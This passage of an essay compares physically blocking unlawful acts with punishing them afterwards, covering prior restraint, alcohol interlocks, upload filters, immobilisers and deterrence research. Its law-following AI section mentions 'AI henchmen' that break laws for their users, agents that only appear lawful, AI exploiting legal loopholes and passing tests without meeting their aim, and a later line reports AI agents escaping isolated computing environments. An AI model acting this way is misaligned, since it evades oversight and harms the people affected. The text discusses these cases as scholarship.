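Mill's warning doesn't apply equally to every block. He was writing about restrictions on lawful acts that might help someone commit a crime, but a speed limiter restricts only the forbidden act. Atkins made a similar claim for the Sysop, telling Sandberg that it would let people handle dangerous technologies and only stop them from using them against others. Punishment can also spread to earlier acts, as when legislators make it a crime to carry burglars' tools. The danger Mill described is greatest when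 a device can't recognise the forbidden act and has to stop something that usually comes before it. The Sysop's refusal to let travellers out of its reach is one such restriction.

### Chilling and freezing

Lawyers have debated prevention and punishment most thoroughly in connection with the press. Until 1695, English printers generally needed a licenser's approval before they could publish. Blackstone preferred preventive justice in general, but he held that freedom of the press meant having no restraints before publication, and that anyone who published something harmful should face the consequences afterwards. American lawyers call an official ban imposed before publication a *prior restraint*.

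The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near's newspaper, the *Saturday Press*, accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters and mixed the accusations with antisemitic abuse. A state law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Near could resume publishing only if he satisfied the court that his paper would no longer be scandalous, or he risked punishment for contempt. The Supreme Court ruled for him, five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called this the essence of censorship and observed that officials who thought Near had lied could sue him for libel. He accepted that the government could block publication in a few cases, such as news of when troopships would sail in wartime.

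Thomas Emerson, in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), explained why licensing tends to suppress more than punishment does. A licenser reviews everything, whereas prosecutors look only at what comes to their attention. A licenser can also suppress a book easily and out of public view, while a prosecutor has to win a trial. And censors tend to find things to forbid because that is their job.

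Alexander Bickel, who had represented the *New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote that a criminal statute chills speech but a prior restraint freezes it. Chief Justice Warren Burger repeated the contrast in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), in which the court struck down an order limiting reporting before a murder trial, and added that the freeze lasts "at least for the time". In June 1971, for example, court orders kept the *Times* from printing more of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, for about two weeks, which is a long time in a debate about a war.

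Rich argues that government blocks on speech are "true prior restraints". American courts usually tolerate a criminal law that covers a little lawful speech, because a defendant can argue that the law shouldn't apply to him. If the state required filters to stop child pornography and they also stopped a lawful photograph, the photographer would have no trial at which to make that argument. She could sue, but only if she knew the photograph had been blocked.

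In *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), the law professor John Jeffries argued that courts had confused licensing with injunctions. Under licensing, people need an official's approval before they publish anything. An injunction is a judge's order, usually made after hearing both sides, that forbids a particular publication. Jeffries accepted the objections to licensing but thought that injunctions were often no worse than punishment. An injunction threatens the publisher with punishment for contempt, much as a criminal statute threatens him with prosecution. It is more likely to stop the person it names, but it applies only to that person. A vaguely worded criminal statute can frighten editors across the country, and so may suppress more lawful speech overall.

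The Pentagon Papers case gives this some support. Other newspapers printed parts of the same documents while the order bound the *Times*, and the government then had to pursue each newspaper separately.

Injunctions do have one serious drawback. American courts generally don't let a person who has defied an order argue at his contempt trial that the order was unconstitutional, although someone who breaks a statute can argue that the statute is. Martin Luther King and other civil-rights marchers went to jail in Birmingham, Alabama, because of this rule. But that seems a reason to change the contempt rule, not to prefer a vague statute.

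Jeffries's argument supports some kinds of blocking more than others. An editor can defy a statute or an injunction but not a filter, so "freeze" describes a filter better than it describes an injunction. If a company's filter removes one video after a judge has watched it and heard from its maker, the block is as narrow as an injunction and stops little lawful speech. A filter that checks every upload is much closer to seventeenth-century licensers, though far quicker.

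### A worked comparison

Whether blocking or punishment prevents more lawful acts depends largely on how often each method makes mistakes and how rare the forbidden acts are. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

Suppose that people would carry out 100,000 acts if there were no enforcement, and that 1,000 of them are harmful. A block that stops 99% of the harmful acts and wrongly stops 1% of the lawful ones would prevent 990 harmful acts and 990 lawful ones. A sanction that deters 70% of the harmful acts and 0.5% of the lawful ones would prevent 700 harmful acts and 495 lawful ones.

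Now suppose that only 100 of the 100,000 acts are harmful and that the error rates stay the same.

| | Harms that still happen | Lawful acts lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful acts: block | 10 | 990 |
| 1,000 harmful acts: sanction | 300 | 495 |
| 100 harmful acts: block | 1 | 999 |
| 100 harmful acts: sanction | 30 | about 500 |

In the first case, replacing the sanction with the block prevents 290 more harms but also 495 more lawful acts, or about 1.7 lawful acts for each extra harm prevented. In the second case, it prevents only 29 more harms and about 500 more lawful acts, or about 17 for each extra harm. The block is equally accurate in both cases, but about 91% of the people it stops in the second case have done nothing wrong, compared with half in the first.

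In general, let *h* be the share of acts that are harmful. The block catches a share *b* of these and wrongly stops a share *a* of the rest, while the sanction deters a share *d* and chills a share *c*. If a harm is *H* times as bad as the loss of a lawful act, and the block both catches more and loses more, it does better when

*H* > [(1 − *h*) / *h*] × [(*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *d*)].

The first bracket measures how rare the harmful acts are, and the second compares the block's extra mistakes with its extra success. If the block wrongly stops no more lawful acts than the sanction deters, it is the better option however rare the harm is.

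Drunk driving shows that blocking interferes much more narrowly when the harmful act is more common. Rich cites a 2007 survey in which 2.2% of drivers on weekend nights were over the legal limit. With the invented error rates, an alcohol lock would then block about 0.8 lawful journeys for each extra drunk journey it prevented, which almost anyone would accept. If only one driver in a thousand is drunk on a Tuesday morning, it would block about 17 for each one prevented.

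The model treats all lost acts as equally valuable, which favours the block. Chilling mostly removes acts that people don't care much about, since someone who badly wants to do a lawful act will often take the risk. A faulty lock stops a trip to the doctor as readily as a trip to the cinema. If the average act lost to overblocking is worth twice as much as the average act lost to chilling, a harm in the first case has to be about five times as bad as the loss of a chilled act before the block is the better method. But an editor may drop a story that matters far more to the public than to him, so the loss from chilling can be greater than his own preferences suggest. Some wrongful stops are also minor. If the driver can start the car at the second attempt, so that a stop is only half as bad as the loss of a chilled act, the two methods lose equal value in lawful acts, and the block is better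 in the first case because it prevents more harm.

Punishment also harms the people it punishes, and blocking avoids this. Suppose the police catch one offender in ten and each punishment is as bad as losing ten lawful acts. If there are 1,000 would-be harmful acts, 300 happen and 30 people are punished, which does as much harm as losing 300 lawful acts. Blocking is then better if each harmful act is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a lost lawful act, instead of 1.7 times. If there are only 100 would-be harmful acts, the police catch just three people, and this threshold falls only from 17 to 16. Sparing offenders is therefore a strong reason to block common offences but a weak reason to block rare ones, unless the punishments are very severe.

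Designers of a blocking system can partly choose its error rates. Rich recommends setting an alcohol lock slightly below the legal limit, so that it stops almost all drunk drivers but also some who are just under the limit. He notes that this reverses Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He thinks the reversal is justified because a stopped driver suffers much less than a convicted one, and because even a legal amount of alcohol makes driving more dangerous. He is more worried about malfunctions, which can keep a completely sober person from getting to work or to the doctor.

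Even tiny error rates matter for the Sysop because it checks so much. If six billion people each do a thousand things a day that it has to check, and it wrongly refuses one in a million, it would make six million wrongful refusals a day. If one act in a billion is an attempted killing, a Sysop that stops 99% of them would save 1,740 more lives a day than a threat that deters 70%. Even if the threat deterred no harmless acts, the Sysop would make about 3,400 wrongful refusals for each extra life it saved. That is a good trade if a refusal is a moment's annoyance, but a much worse one if the Sysop often refuses to let people have a child.

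Nobody has reliable figures for the formula. A device can log every act it stops, but somebody still has to investigate which of those acts were lawful, and the log intrudes on privacy. Chilling leaves even less evidence, because people who hold back from lawful acts usually tell no one.

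## Mistakes, emergencies and justified rule-breaking

An alcohol lock can malfunction and stop a sober driver. It can also work properly and stop a man who has drunk three glasses of wine from driving his injured neighbour to hospital, even though most people would want the neighbour to get there. People sometimes have good reason to break a rule. If the rule is enforced by punishment, they can act and explain themselves afterwards, but a block usually prevents them from acting at all.

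### Rules, standards and the park gate

Grimmelmann used the difference between a rule ("no faster than 70") and a standard ("with reasonable care") to show what software cannot do. The American lawyer and economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the essential difference is timing, since legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides afterwards what a standard required. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the possible cases first, but less to apply. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often, while standards suit those too rare or varied to be worth working out beforehand.

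At the end of 1995, Montana dropped its numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required only a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Three years later, the state's supreme court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven at 85 mph, because drivers could not tell from the wording what speed was lawful. In 1999, Montana adopted a limit of 75 mph.

Rules are clearer, but they miss cases. Hart gave the example of a by-law that forbids vehicles in a park. The lawmakers had cars and buses in mind, and then a child arrives with an electric toy car. Hart explained that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they cannot have decided exactly what they want. Nobody had weighed the quiet of the park against the pleasure of children with toy cars. Sandberg's undecidable threats are a harder version of the problem, since no amount of thought would classify them in advance.

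Suppose a council's by-law bans vehicles from a park. If the council enforces it with fines, a court can rule that toy cars don't count as vehicles and that an ambulance driver deserves no penalty. If the council blocks the gate with steel posts, the ambulance can't get in. The by-law is equally imperfect in both cases, but fines allow a court to make the exceptions it left out.

### Judging an attempt and judging an act

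*The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) describes a driver who gets a speeding fine from an automatic camera. A court can cancel the fine once he explains that his wife was in the car and her waters had just broken. Custers uses the case as an example of technology that cannot judge circumstances. But the camera only issues a fine, which can be cancelled afterwards. A speed limiter would have slowed the driver on the way to the hospital, with nobody he could persuade to let him go faster, and a later court ruling could not have undone the delay.

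A car that enforces the speed limit could let the driver give a reason for speeding, but anyone can make one up. A court can check the reason by requesting hospital records and questioning the driver under oath. These checks take too long for an emergency, so the law generally lets people act first and justify themselves afterwards.

### Emergencies

Many legal systems have a defence of necessity. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, justifies an otherwise criminal act if the person believes it necessary to avoid a harm and that harm is greater than the one the law was meant to prevent. The defence fails if the legislature has plainly ruled it out, and a person who recklessly caused the emergency may lose it. Almost every part of this test depends on information that is not available to a limiter or a lock.

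Rich counts the loss of such acts as a drawback of making crime impossible. Besides the dash to the hospital, he mentions a captain who enters an embargoed port to escape a storm. Normally the prosecutor drops such a case or the court accepts the defence. Lawmakers could write exceptions for the emergencies they expect, but Rich says that any exception invites abuse. If a speed limiter had a hospital setting, people who were late for work would use it too.

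### Crimes that the law later approves

Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law in protest, and courts rarely excuse it. In *United States v. Schoon* (1992), a federal appeals court refused the necessity defence to protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American policy in El Salvador. The court held that the defence is never available to people who break one law to protest against something else.

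A protester may not want to be excused from punishment. Martin Luther King wrote from the Birmingham jail that a person who breaks an unjust law must do it openly and accept the penalty. Rich similarly argues that when opponents of the Vietnam War burned their draft cards, the illegality of the act could be part of the message. If a barrier makes the illegal act impossible, a protester cannot break the law and accept the penalty.

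Sometimes the law later changes to allow what the rule-breakers did. In 1960 black students began sitting at lunch counters that served only white customers, and police arrested many for trespass. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 opened the counters to everyone, and the Supreme Court then threw out sit-in convictions that were still under appeal.

Rich adds that breaking a law may be the best or only way to get a court to strike it down. The Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in 1967, when Mildred and Richard Loving appealed their convictions. Texas's bans on burning the flag and on gay sex ended the same way, after the state convicted Gregory Lee Johnson under the first and John Lawrence and Tyron Garner under the second.

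These cases are weaker evidence than Rich suggests. California's ban on interracial marriage ended in 1948, nineteen years before Virginia's, without anyone having to commit a crime. A county clerk refused Andrea Perez and Sylvester Davis a marriage licence, and they sued. The refusal was almost a block, since they could not marry in the state without a licence. But they knew what they had been stopped from doing, who had stopped them and which court to go to.

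Rich's second drawback applies when people lack that knowledge. Legislators pass criminal laws and prosecutors enforce them in public, so people who think a law is unjust have occasions to say so. When a block removes an option, the person affected may not notice, or may not know that the government is responsible, so the law can fall behind what people believe without anyone complaining. Lessig has the same worry about hidden rules, which suggests that a block should at least come with a notice naming the authority behind it.

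Custers compares the development of law to evolution. Disobedience, patchy enforcement and judges' discretion supply variation, as mutations do, and legislators and courts select from it. He cites blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and which several have since repealed. Officials could stop enforcing these laws before anyone repealed them, whereas a filter that blocked blasphemous books would have kept working until somebody decided to switch it off.

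He admits that mutations are usually harmful and that evolution doesn't necessarily improve anything. The analogy also leaves out the victims. A burglar departs from the norm as much as a blasphemer does, but legislators learn nothing useful from another burglary. The argument is strongest for rules that people seriously dispute and whose breach does little harm.

Whistleblowing is a harder case because it can hurt somebody and still serve the public. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2025), in *Automated law enforcement*, holds that societies have an interest in legitimate breaches of the law, such as whistleblowing. Daniel Ellsberg could leak the Pentagon Papers because, in 1969, he could carry them out of the office and photocopy them. An office today can use software that blocks the copying of secret files, which would stop a whistleblower like Ellsberg as well as a spy.

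Businesses also use the gap between law and enforcement. The Mercatus Center, an American research institute that favours free markets, uses the phrase "technological civil disobedience" for companies and individuals who use new devices to get round laws they object to. Rich also thinks innovation can begin with conduct of doubtful legality. But an entrepreneur who ignores a licensing rule hopes to profit and avoid the penalty, while King went to jail. The entrepreneur may be right about the rule, though his willingness to break it is much weaker evidence of that.

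### Is there a right to violate the law?

Lawyers' usual objections to automatic enforcement were that it checks many innocent people and may make them afraid to behave naturally. In 2019, the German legal scholar Timo Rademacher argued that better AI would weaken these objections, since a sufficiently accurate system would hardly trouble anyone who obeyed the law. Opponents would then have to explain what is wrong with stopping people who really are breaking it. He used the idea of a right to violate the law to look for limits that would still apply to such a system.

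One possible answer comes from Germany's Constitutional Court, which reasoned in a 2018 ruling on automatic number-plate scanning that people in a free society should not constantly have to account for their honesty. This objection applies even when the scanner makes no mistakes, but it applies less to a barrier that keeps no records and treats everyone alike.

Custers calls a right to break the law an oxymoron, because rules would be pointless if people could choose which to obey. He would rather give police officers and judges the power not to enforce a rule. This discretion helps someone whose offence a camera has reported, but not someone who needs to break a rule and is stopped by a barrier.

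Beaucamp (2022), in a German book on copyright filters, describes an actual freedom to commit a crime, which the legal system has more or less implied and automated enforcement removes. This idea isn't contradictory, because a person may object to the state making an offence impossible while accepting that the state may punish him for it. The remaining question is which offences the objection is valid for, since hardly anyone would defend an actual freedom to murder.

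### The upload-filter ruling

The EU Court of Justice has had to decide how far automatic blocking may go. A 2019 EU directive makes large sharing platforms liable for copyrighted material that their users upload, unless the platforms make their best efforts to keep out works that the owners have identified. Poland asked the court to annul the rule, arguing that it forced platforms to filter all uploads and so violated freedom of expression.

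The court rejected Poland's challenge in April 2022, in case C-401/19. It agreed that large platforms cannot comply without automatic filters and that these filters restrict expression. It also found that removing material only after a complaint would restrict users less but protect copyright less effectively. The court upheld the filters because the directive includes safeguards on their use.

A filter that might block lawful uploads because it cannot adequately distinguish them from unlawful ones is incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms have to act only on works whose owners have given them the relevant information. Nobody may require them to block an upload if they would have to assess its content independently to find it unlawful. Users may still quote, criticise and parody, and they must have a quick way to complain, with human review of the decision and then access to a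 court.

The ruling largely follows the distinction between rules and standards. Software can establish that a video contains four minutes of a particular film, but whether the video is a parody depends on what it means, so the platform should let the video through and leave the film's owner to object. The court did not say how many mistakes an adequate filter may make, however, and read strictly, its test would rule out any filter that ever wrongly blocks a parody.

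Germany had already put a practical version of this into law. The law presumes that some short extracts are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of a film or 160 characters of a text, if they make up less than half of the original and the user has combined them with other material. These extracts normally go online and stay there while the platform considers the owner's complaint, so the judgment comes after the act, as it does with punishment.

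### AI agents that refuse illegal instructions

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks for somebody, such as buying goods or writing software. Designers would have to build these agents to refuse illegal instructions, at least in high-stakes work such as government.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever that benefits the user. Holding the user liable would lead a henchman to avoid offences that are easy to detect and trace, as Becker would have predicted of a human criminal. Liability is also weakest in government, the setting that worries them most, because legal immunities often protect governments and their officials. There they would require proof that an agent follows the law before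 anyone may use it. They also consider keeping henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure, which is a small step towards Yudkowsky's substrate that blocks harmful acts.

Earlier scholars expected programmers to translate a few laws into code, but AI systems can now read and reason about statutes in ordinary language. Unlike a speed limiter, an agent of this kind could therefore apply standards as well as rules, and consult a lawyer in a hard case. O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist on perfect obedience to every law. They prioritize the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and are open to letting an agent sometimes do what may turn out to be illegal.

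Because the law makes exceptions for necessity, an agent that followed the whole law could exceed a speed limit to get a passenger to a hospital. It would still have trouble checking whether the passenger was ill. It would also refuse to help with most civil disobedience, which is illegal by definition. Protesters could act without the agent, but this would become harder as people did more things through such agents.

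The proposal partly answers Lessig's concern about systems that need nobody's loyalty. A government staffed by AI henchmen would have no officials to refuse an unlawful order, and law-following agents would restore that check. They would not restore the check that comes from people refusing to apply a valid law they think unjust. Northern juries did this when they refused to convict people for helping runaway slaves, where a law-following agent would have applied the law.

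Critics doubt that the plan can be carried out. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that it works only if compliance lasts and outsiders can verify it, and that otherwise it would reward agents for appearing lawful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a human does them but harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. Concepts such as criminal intent also don't transfer easily to machines. This is Hart's toy car problem again, since lawmakers wrote existing laws with people in mind.

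*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to maximize profit legally might find loopholes that no human understands. Threats of punishment would not prevent this because the AI would break no law, and building the AI to refuse only illegal acts would fail for the same reason. The paper leaves open whether an AI could instead come to see the law as binding on it, partly because AI systems tend to find ways to pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure.

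The field is young. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not try to state a consensus.

### Overrides, appeals, narrow rules and expiry dates

Designers and legislators can make a block more forgiving in several ways, and each gives up some of its power to prevent.

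An *override* lets a person carry out the blocked act, usually leaving a record for review. Many hospitals have one for patients' records, which staff call "breaking the glass". A nurse covering for a sick colleague clicks through a warning, types a reason and opens the file. Becker's expected sanction, rather than the software, now keeps her from reading a celebrity's file, because a reviewer may notice and the hospital may discipline her. Without review, an override leaves only a nudge. New cars in the EU, for example, must have a system that warns or slows a speeding driver, but the driver can override it by pressing harder on the pedal.

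Reviewing overrides afterwards can also fail. In 2006 Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the logs of a Norwegian hospital system and found that staff used the emergency route too often for it to count as an exception. Staff made so many entries, and gave so many uninformative reasons, that nobody could audit the logs for misuse. The useful reasons still showed where the ordinary permissions were wrong, so overrides can supply some of the information about bad rules that Custers fears losing.

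Whether to allow an override depends on who would use it. Let *s* be the share of uses that are genuine emergencies, *E* the harm of refusing one of them, and *H* the harm that an abuser does. If the emergencies would otherwise go unmet and the block would otherwise hold, the override does more good than harm when

*sE* > (1 − *s*)*H*, or equivalently *s* > *H* / (*E* + *H*).

If a nurse's prying does a tenth as much harm as leaving a patient without treatment, the override is worth having as long as more than about 9% of its uses are genuine. If an abuser could do a thousand times as much harm as refusing a genuine request would, more than 99.9% of uses must be genuine. Review raises the genuine share, *s*, by deterring abusers, but it only deters those who expect that they could still be punished afterwards.

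An *appeal* lets someone consider the reasons for an act, but the act usually has to wait. Appeals also help only if people use them. In the first half of 2021, YouTube's Content ID system, which finds videos that match copyrighted works, produced about 720 million claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than one in a hundred, and won about 60% of those disputes. Those who didn't dispute a claim may have had no case, or may not have bothered. Custers suggests that people give up because they don't notice the restriction, think it hopeless to fight, or can't tell whom to contact.

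A *narrow rule* blocks only the clearest cases. A limiter set at 100 miles an hour would stop driving that almost nobody can justify, and police would still fine people who drove between 70 and 100. The driver with an injured friend would get most of the speed he wants, but so would the reckless driver. The upload-filter ruling narrows filters in the same way.

An *expiry date* makes legislators defend a block again after some years, which answers part of Rich's complaint about silenced debate. Custers reports that the Netherlands amends its laws every five years on average, and that the laws it abolishes have lasted about 25 years. If a block lapses while the underlying law stays in force, police and courts take over enforcing that law. In American copyright law, by contrast, the ban on breaking digital locks stays in force while exemptions from it lapse after three years.

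Custers proposes giving officers discretion on the principle of "comply or explain". They would normally enforce a rule but could depart from it if they gave a reason, and technology would record the departures to keep them consistent. For a barrier, this would mean stationing an official with a key beside it, much as a council might give the ambulance service a key to the posts at a park gate, though the ambulance would still lose time unlocking them.

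### When courts are wrong

Courts that punish people afterwards give reasons and hear appeals, but they also make grave mistakes. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Many drivers with a good excuse pay their fines because going to court costs more. Judges also know the outcome, and may treat a driver who reached the hospital safely more leniently than one who took the same risk and hit a cyclist.

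Courts correct mistakes one case at a time, while an engineer can fix a faulty filter for everybody at once. But the fault affects everybody until she learns of it and fixes it. This is a reason to prefer blocks that people can see and whose failures they can easily report.

The strongest reply to the argument from emergencies is that a court comes too late for some victims. It can excuse a man who drove drunk to save his neighbour, or imprison him if he killed a child on the way, but it can't undo the child's death. The man also judged the emergency himself, while frightened and after three glasses of wine, and an ambulance might have been quicker.

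But wrongly blocking an act can also cause irreversible harm, since the neighbour may die because the car won't start. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to block an act only if allowing the act would cause more of it than blocking would. For drunk driving, that depends on how often drunk drivers are really trying to save someone and how often an ambulance could have come instead. Releasing a deadly virus is a much easier case, because it could have millions of victims and hardly anybody could have a good reason to do it.

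## How well punishment deters and blocking prevents

Whether to block an act also depends on how well the threat of punishment would deter it. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) sorts law enforcement methods partly by when they take effect. The state can prevent an act, punish it whether or not it does harm, or punish only if harm follows. A fence keeps people from dumping waste in a reservoir, a fine punishes those who dump it, and a lawsuit makes them pay if the water is poisoned. On Shavell's analysis, prevention has the advantage when the state can't punish offenders heavily enough or is unlikely to catch them, provided it knows enough beforehand to tell which acts to stop.

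### When a threat is too weak

Suppose a firm can save $20,000 by dumping solvent beside a reservoir. There is a one-in-ten chance that the solvent reaches the water and does $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100,000 and the firm ought not to do it. If the firm has $300,000 and the state traces half of all leaks to their source, a penalty for actual harm costs the firm on average

0.5 × 0.1 × $300,000 = $15,000.

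The firm will therefore dump the solvent. The state does better if it fines dumping itself, because it then no longer has to wait for a leak. If inspectors catch one dumper in five, the expected fine is 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000, which is enough. But if the firm has only $50,000, the expected fine falls to $10,000 and the firm dumps again. In general, a threat works only if

*p* × *w* > *b*,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *w* is the most that the state can take from the offender and *b* is what he gains. Prison raises *w* for people with little money, but it is expensive and has a limit of its own. When the highest possible penalty is too small, the state needs a fence.

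Blocking an act, for example by fencing off a reservoir, requires the state to know in advance that the act is bad. This is easy to know about pouring solvent into a reservoir, since hardly anyone has a good reason to do it. It is harder to know about most acts, because the person acting often knows more than the state does about the risks and their own reasons. A state that makes firms pay for the harm they cause can leave them to work out which precautions are worth taking.

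### Attackers who expect to die, and disasters

The state cannot punish a suicide attacker who succeeds. He may still fear failure, though, and threats can work on the people who make his bombs, who usually want to live. Some governments have also threatened his family. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor studied Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses during the second intifada. They found that destroying the homes of suicide attackers and their accomplices led to fewer suicide attacks, while demolishing houses because of their location led to more. The demolitions that reduced attacks punished relatives who may have done nothing wrong, which Hart's choosing system would forbid.

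Blocking avoids that injustice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators made airlines fit reinforced cockpit doors that lock from the inside. But a barrier can also help the wrong person. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could request entry with an emergency code, but the designers had let whoever was inside refuse entry, in case a hijacker learned the code.

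Threats also fail when an accident could do far more damage than anyone could pay for. A company with assets of $1 billion might run a laboratory that could cause $100 billion of harm. If a $5 million precaution would reduce the chance of such an accident by one in a thousand, it is worth $100 million to the public but only $1 million to the company, which can't lose more than it has. The company therefore won't take the precaution unless the state makes it a condition of operating. And if a disaster destroys the courts, no one can count on them to punish those responsible.

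Catastrophic harm thus meets Shavell's first condition easily, but it may not meet his third. Governments know exactly what to lock up for smallpox, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep the live virus. Nobody knows what to lock up for inventions that don't exist yet, which was Sandberg's objection to the Sysop.

### Certainty and severity

Becker's formula implies that, for people indifferent to risk, making punishment more severe can deter as well as making it more likely, so the state could save money on police by lengthening sentences. Most evidence goes against this. The criminologist Nagin (2013) reviewed studies of police presence in *Deterrence* and found that they consistently show a deterrent effect, whether the state hires more officers or deploys them differently. Lengthening sentences that are already long has at most a modest effect. A year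 earlier, a National Research Council committee chaired by Nagin concluded that studies of the death penalty couldn't show whether it raises the murder rate, lowers it or has no effect.

After a terrorist bomb destroyed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police guards outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky compared car thefts on blocks with and without guards, before and after the guards were posted. Blocks with a guard had about 75% fewer thefts than blocks without one. The guards are a plausible cause of the difference, since the government chose the blocks for reasons unrelated to car theft. The guards had no detectable effect even one or two blocks away.

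Severity does have some effect. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for a third felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared this group with people who had stood trial twice for serious offences but had only one such conviction. Arrests were 17 to 20% lower in the group facing the longer sentence. To get this reduction, California had to imprison people for decades.

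Durlauf and Nagin argue that the certainty of punishment has a large deterrent effect and that the costs of current levels of severity may outweigh the benefits. Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, suggests this is because much of what people fear about being caught is the disapproval of others, which depends little on the length of the sentence. Long sentences may also do harm. Prison can make people more likely to offend again, according to *Five Things About Deterrence*, a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency.

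Tyler (2024) ranks certainty of punishment first, speed second and severity last. The evidence for speed is less settled. Nagin points out that someone facing prison might reasonably prefer to get it over with, so a delay doesn't always soften the threat. In Hawaii, a judge began sending people on probation to jail for a few days as soon as they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. In a randomised trial, people treated this way were about half as likely as others to be arrested for a new crime within a year. A later trial in four other states found no reduction in arrests.

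These findings imply a smaller difference in cost between threats and barriers. If threats work mainly because police are likely to catch offenders, the state can't deter crime both effectively and cheaply by punishing a few people severely.

### Immobilisers and the thieves who went elsewhere

Car theft offers a direct way to study blocking, because in the late 1990s the European Union required an electronic immobiliser in every new car. The device keeps the engine from starting unless it detects the right key. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used the rule as a natural experiment in the Netherlands. Owners who choose to buy an immobiliser may also park more carefully, which would make the device look more effective than it is. Requiring one in every new car largely removes that problem.

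An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* estimated that the device had halved car theft, but the published estimate is 40%. Both figures allow for *displacement*, in which offenders who are blocked in one place commit crimes elsewhere, in this case by stealing older cars that had no immobiliser. Preventing one theft took 34 devices at 50 euros each, so the owners of 33 cars paid for a device that prevented no theft. The total of 1,700 euros is still well below the value of most cars.

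Displacement explains why some studies report larger effects. Farrell, in *The Great American Car Crime Decline*, found that thefts of American cars with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched group. Such a comparison can exaggerate the benefit to society. Suppose thieves steal 100 cars a year from each of two groups. Immobilisers fitted to one group then stop 60 thefts, but 20 of those thieves take an unprotected car instead. Thefts of protected cars fall to 40 and thefts of unprotected cars rise to 120. Protected cars now have 67% fewer thefts than unprotected cars, but total thefts have fallen by only 20%, from 200 to 160.

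Complete displacement seems to be rare. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit and found displacement in about a quarter of the observations. In a similar share, crime fell nearby too, perhaps because offenders didn't know how far the measure extended. Displacement depends largely on what the offender wants. A teenager who wants a joyride may give up, while a gang that exports cars will look for another method. Some thieves began breaking into houses to steal car keys. Requiring a device in every car leaves fewer easy targets than letting owners choose whether to buy one, which is an argument for Rich's impossibility structures over voluntary locks.

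The United States never required immobilisers, but most manufacturers fitted them anyway. Hyundai and Kia fitted them to only about a quarter of their 2015 models, compared with 96% for other makers. In 2022, videos showing how to start the unprotected cars spread on social media, and thefts of those cars soared.

Even a good immobiliser makes theft harder rather than impossible. Car thefts in Australia fell by about half as the devices spread, from 127,141 in 2000 to 64,050 in 2006. But 23% of the stolen cars had an approved immobiliser, according to *Car thieves immobilised*, an insurance-industry news report. Thieves in Europe later learned to relay the signal from a keyless fob inside a house to the car outside, so that the car responded as if the owner were next to it. Software barriers can fail too. In 2026, AI agents got out of computing environments that were supposed to isolate them.

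### Alcohol locks for convicted drivers

Courts have ordered convicted drunk drivers to install ignition interlocks since the 1980s. In the 1990s, a randomised trial in Maryland assigned 1,387 repeat offenders to a programme that required an interlock or to the usual supervision. During the first year, the interlock group was about 65% less likely to commit another alcohol-related traffic offence. Reviews of other studies have found similar reductions.

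The benefit of an ignition interlock largely disappears once the device is removed. Rearrest rates then return to roughly those of comparable drivers who never had one. The interlock therefore seems to prevent drunk driving without changing the driver's habits, as one would expect of a method that doesn't rely on persuasion. A six-month order reduces drunk driving for only about six months.

These figures describe drivers who had an interlock in their car. Many offenders say they don't own a car, or accept a suspended licence and drive anyway, and a driver can borrow a friend's car. Studies of whole states include all these people and find smaller effects. In states that require interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving, deaths in alcohol-related crashes were about 15% lower than elsewhere.

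### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

The seat-belt interlock that American drivers rejected in the 1970s applied to everybody. Regulators required it for the 1974 model year, and most manufacturers met the rule with a system that let the engine start only if the people in the front seats had sat down and then buckled up. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Belt use in these cars was much higher than in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer. But a large minority still drove unbelted, often because someone had disconnected the system.

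In October 1974, little more than a year after the first of these cars went on sale, President Gerald Ford signed a law that barred regulators from requiring the interlock. The law also limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds.

Punishment later achieved much of what the interlock had failed to do. New York began fining people for not wearing seat belts at the end of 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually passed a seat belt law for adults. Nationally, belt use rose from about 14% in the early 1980s to about 91% in 2024, helped by advertising and habit. The fines were small and the police caught few people, so most drivers probably began buckling up for reasons other than the expected penalty. The interlock might have produced the same habit faster, but it annoyed voters every time they started their cars.

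### Limiters for the worst speeders

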